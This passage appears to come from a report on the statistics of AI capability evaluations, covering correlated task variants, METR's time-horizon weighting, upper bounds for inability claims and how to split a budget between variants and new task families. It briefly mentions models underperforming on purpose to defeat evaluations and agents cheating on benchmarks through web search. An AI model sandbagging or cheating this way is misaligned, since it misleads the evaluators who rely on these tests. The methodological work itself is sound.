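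Twenty unrelated models with a dangerous capability are hard to find, and an evaluator would learn much less from one or two. The tested model also has to resemble the reference models. If only the tested model underperforms on purpose, the control makes the suite look more sensitive than it is. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed on them.

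Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for evaluations that find nothing. The fields most relevant to related tasks could look like this for the sixty failures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of one trial | One task; ten variants of each of six templates |
| Trials and successes | 60 and 0 |
| Correlation within templates | Unknown; assumed to be 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Effective number of tasks | 16.2 to 8.2 |
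| Exact upper bound from the actual counts | 4.9% |
| Upper bound adjusted for clustering | 11% to 23% (beta-binomial) |
| Success rate of a positive control | Not measured |

Kaur's template needs a correction before developers use it for suites like this one. It defines m as the number of answers generated per prompt, then uses that m to calculate the effective number. An evaluator who ran each of the sixty tasks once would enter m = 1 and get an effective number of 60, whatever the value of ρ. Elsewhere in the paper, m is the average size of a cluster of related prompts, which is ten in this example. The template should have separate fields for answers per prompt and average cluster size.

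Published evaluations rarely contain the information these fields require. In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in the nine documents included exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and no document described how the trials depended on each other. The review covered rates of harmful output, so it is only indirect evidence about how developers report failures on cyber tasks.

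Jin and colleagues compared what earlier evaluation suites report and found no measure of uncertainty for WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, or for HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests.

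## How should related tasks be weighted, and are more variants worth adding?

METR gives tasks from large families less weight. It uses its suite to measure a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model would complete half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families: 157 from HCAST, 66 that take a person less than a minute, and five machine-learning research tasks from a collection called RE-Bench. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts a lower chance of success on longer tasks, then finds the length at which that chance is one half.

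### METR's weights and resampling

In this fit, each task in a family of k tasks has a weight of 1/√k. Each task in a family of twenty therefore has 0.22 times the influence of a task without relatives, and the whole family has √20, or about 4.5, times the influence of such a task.

METR calculates its error bars by resampling task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It resamples tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, then recalculates the weights and refits the curve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, used 10,000 of these samples to get a 95% interval. The interval reflects how strongly results within a family are actually correlated, even if the weights suit a different intra-family correlation ρ. The method can't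 give a useful interval for a model that fails every task, because every new sample would contain only failures.

METR also used its prediction tests, which leave out one family at a time, to compare curve shapes. A curve with the same steepness for all models gave better predictions than any other, including METR's usual curve, which has a separate steepness for each model.

### What the square root assumes

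Suppose that every family has the same expected success rate, so that each family's average estimates one common average. By the design-effect formula, the variance of a family's average is proportional to [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k. The most precise way to combine several estimates of one quantity is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The whole family then gets a weight of k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], and each of its tasks gets

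best weight per task = 1 / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

which is one divided by the family's design effect. When ρ is 0, this gives all tasks equal weight. When ρ is 1, it gives all families equal weight, however many tasks they contain.

METR's weight is the best one if 1 + (k − 1)ρ = √k. Because k − 1 is (√k − 1)(√k + 1), this means

ρ = 1 / (1 + √k).

The square root is ideal only if ρ is 0.41 for a pair of tasks, 0.33 for a family of four and 0.18 for a family of twenty, so tasks in large families must resemble each other less than tasks in small ones. That is plausible when people write the tasks, since twenty tasks are probably more varied than two. It is less plausible when a program generates variants from a template, because the fiftieth variant is as similar to the first as the second was. With fifty variants and ρ = 0.4, the whole family should have 2.4 times the weight of a single task, but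 the square root gives it 7.1 times.

An invented suite shows how much the choice of weights can reduce precision. It is the same size as METR's, with 230 tasks in 80 families. Of these families, 46 have one task, 31 have four and three have twenty. The table gives the effective number of tasks for estimating the common average.

| ρ | Equal task weights | Square-root weights | Equal family weights | Best weights |
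|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 184 | 119 | 230 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 134 | 108 | 136 |
| 0.4 | 63 | 105 | 99 | 109 |
| 1 | 30 | 64 | 80 | 80 |

The square-root weights lose about 20% of the best possible number when ρ is 0 or 1, and much less in between. Equal task weights lose over 60% when ρ is 1, and equal family weights lose nearly half when ρ is 0. Square-root weights are therefore a reasonable choice for families of this size when the evaluator doesn't know ρ.

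If large families are easier or harder than small ones, the weights also change what the evaluator estimates. This happened in FUSE, where counting groups of near-duplicates equally changed Claude Opus 4.5's result. Weighting tasks equally gives an estimate of success on the suite's own mixture of tasks, while weighting families equally gives an estimate of success on a randomly chosen family. The evaluator has to decide which of these the claim is about, whatever the estimate of ρ.

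### Weights matter less than the choice of tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that the trend in time horizons was not sensitive to how they weighted tasks. They estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. METR later found that dropping the weights on the larger suite changed the horizons by less than 10%. The weights are a minor source of uncertainty, because the error bars on a single model's horizon often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

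The trend is especially stable because all models attempt the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually hard tasks of a certain length, every model's horizon comes out too short, but the rate of growth hardly changes. Uncertainty in the human completion times also affects the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

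Changing the tasks has larger effects than changing their weights. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its original 170, removed 15 and revised 53 (METR, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, but attributes most of the changes in horizons to the tasks and to random noise. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Resampling families can't account for such a shift, because it assumes the suite's families are a fair sample of those the evaluator cares about.

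Family labels can also miss relationships that matter for a particular model. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to about 7. METR traced the drop mainly to the five RE-Bench tasks, all of them public. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks all focus on optimisation, and that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at such work. The tasks' names suggest that METR treats each as a separate family. If so, neither its weights nor its resampling would account for this shared strength.

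### Too few tasks where they count

*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post about the original suite, argues that readers drew strong conclusions from very few tasks. During 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and the suite contained only 14 tasks in that range. Six took between two and four hours, and most of those were capture-the-flag challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours but none of the six longer ones. The author suspects Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in cybersecurity.

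If that is right, the six failures amount to fewer than six independent results. A model with an even chance of passing each of six independent tasks would fail all six 1.6% of the time. If four of the six were security challenges that it always passed or failed together, there would be only three independent trials, and it would fail all six tasks 12.5% of the time.

Shorter and longer tasks also shape the fitted curve, so the horizon does not depend on those 14 tasks alone. A commenter on the post estimated horizons without assuming a particular curve, using only tasks of similar length, and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. But using shorter and longer tasks to estimate the horizon works only if difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that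 difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Adding long tasks helps when a suite has few of them. METR's January update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 became about 40% narrower on a logarithmic scale. It would have narrowed by about a third if the long tasks were unrelated and precision depended only on their number. This rough comparison gives no sign that the new tasks merely repeated the old ones. The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain, however, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31.

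The larger suite also soon became too easy to measure new models reliably. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and explained that the suite had few very long tasks. By May, METR's status page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

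METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Measuring high reliability takes even more tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. This agrees with the rule of three, since 3/300 is 1%. By the same rule, an inability claim that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time needs about 300 independent failures.

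The tasks must be highly diverse. If the 300 tasks were ten variants of each of thirty templates and ρ were 0.3, they would count as 81 independent tasks, and the limit would rise to roughly 3.7%. Diversity also limits the damage from faulty tasks. METR notes that the share of broken or wrongly scored tasks must be far below 1%, since otherwise even a perfect model would seem to fall short of 99%. In a suite with ten variants per template, one faulty template would spoil ten of the 300 tasks, or 3.3%.

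### How many variants per family?

An evaluator with a fixed budget can write many families with few variants each or fewer families with more variants. Survey statisticians face the same choice when they decide how many households to interview in each village. Let C be the cost of creating a family and c the cost of each variant in it, including the first. A budget B then pays for F = B / (C + mc) families with m variants each. The variance of the suite's average is proportional to

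[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / F = (C + mc) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / B.

Multiplying out the two brackets gives two terms that depend on m. One is C(1 − ρ)/m, which falls as m grows, and the other is mcρ, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

best number of variants = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a new family costs 20 times as much as a variant and ρ is 0.4, the best number of variants per family is √30, or about 5.5, and five and six are equally good. The best number is about 13 if ρ is 0.1 and about three if ρ is 0.7.

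The rule minimises the error of an average, but a claim that a model lacks a capability depends on how likely a capable model would be to fail every task. The next table compares four ways to spend a budget of 600 times the cost of one variant, with ρ = 0.4. The last two columns give the 95% upper bound on a model's success rate if it fails every task. The first of these uses the beta-binomial model, and the second treats each family as a single trial.

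| Variants per family | Families | Effective number for an average | Beta-binomial bound | One trial per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 24 | 46 | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 20 | 43 | 4.2% | 13.9% |
| 20 | 15 | 35 | 4.4% | 18.1% |

Under the beta-binomial model, about ten variants are best, because a model that rarely succeeds on a template may still solve one variant in ten. The cautious method in the last column gives no credit for variants, so under that method the whole budget should go to new families. An evaluator should prefer few variants if they expect a model to solve either nearly all of a template's variants or none, and more if they expect low but nonzero success rates on many templates. Five variants is a sensible compromise here, since the bound is close to the best in both columns.

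Real costs are harder to estimate than the formula suggests. Kwa and colleagues timed people for 2,529 hours, nearly all of it on the longer tasks, or roughly 30 hours for each long task with a measured human time. An evaluator can save that time by reusing the measurement when a variant is equivalent to its original. But a variant that might be harder, such as an obfuscated program, needs its own measurement, which removes much of the saving.

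Running costs also count towards c. METR launches six runs per task, and people review any runs that may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. A suite that evaluators run on dozens of models should therefore have fewer variants per family than one they use once.

Extra attempts at the same task take even less work than new variants, but they add little information. Among tasks about as long as its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time overall, the correlation between two attempts at the same task was at least two thirds. In that case, six attempts at one task give no more information about the average success rate than 1.4 independent tasks would.

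### What variants can show

To estimate ρ, which measures how strongly results on related tasks correlate, an evaluator needs at least two tasks in some families and models that solve some of those tasks. A few families with several variants are therefore worth including, even if the budget rule favours single tasks.

Variants also expose memorisation. If a model solves a published challenge but fails versions with a different secret string and slightly different code, it probably remembered the solution. Memorisation is mainly a concern when a developer reports successes, because it can't cause a model to fail the task. But it can indirectly weaken an inability claim. If the reference models in a positive control have seen the solutions, they will succeed more often than equally capable models that haven't, and the suite will seem better at detecting the capability than it is.

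Some failures have little to do with the skill under test, such as a syntax error in a script that uses up the remaining tokens. If a model has a 10% chance of solving any given variant of a template, testing one variant would miss this ability 90% of the time, and testing ten would miss it 35% of the time. Repeating the original task ten times could do as well if the failures came only from randomness in the model's answers. Variants help further when some detail of the original, such as an odd file name or an ambiguous instruction, makes the model fail every time.

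That benefit doesn't extend to errors in the template itself, which reappear in every variant. Variants also can't measure a skill that the template doesn't require. Models solved Honarvar and colleagues' renamed programs almost as often as the originals, which is evidence of robustness to renaming but not of skill with other kinds of vulnerability. Templates that score answers automatically are also convenient for training. A developer could train a model on thousands of generated variants, and its success on a hundred new ones would then be weak evidence of a broader skill.

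### Sources of new families

Evaluators can write new families privately, as METR does for most of its tasks, or take them from competitions as they happen. *CTFusion* describes a system that enters AI agents in live capture-the-flag competitions, where no solutions have been published yet. All agents share one team account but work separately, and the system submits only the first correct answer to each challenge, so the agents affect the human contest less. It was tested with three language models and two agent programs in five competitions. The paper also reports that existing benchmarks, which reuse old challenges, allowed contamination and potential cheating when an agent could search the web.

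Live competitions supply new challenges that the evaluator doesn't have to write, and the organisers have good reason to make them different from last year's. But challenges in one competition can still be related, because they often share authors, infrastructure and a level of difficulty. SekaiCTF 2023, for example, included both Noisy CRC and Noisier CRC. If five competitions supplied thirty challenges each and ρ within a competition were only 0.05, the 150 challenges would count as about 61 independent ones. Running agents separately, as CTFusion does, keeps one agent's work from influencing another's, but it doesn't make the challenges any less similar.

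Competitions also make it hard to compare models over time. Participants publish their solutions once a contest ends, so a model released six months later has to be tested on different challenges. The evaluator then can't compare the two models' scores on the same tasks, and the later model may do worse only because its contest was harder. Private families allow such comparisons as long as they stay private. They also let the evaluator choose tasks that match a specific risk, such as attacks on industrial control systems, which a given competition may not include.

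AI systems currently seem better suited to producing variants than new families, though they might eventually make families cheaper. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. This is only indirect evidence about the cost of a family, because designing a whole evaluation is harder than writing one security challenge. If AI makes variants cheaper while people still have to invent the families, C/c rises and the budget rule gives more variants per family, about twelve at a ratio of 100 and ρ = 0.4. At that ρ, the effective number of tasks for an average would still be at most 2.5 per family, however cheap the variants became.
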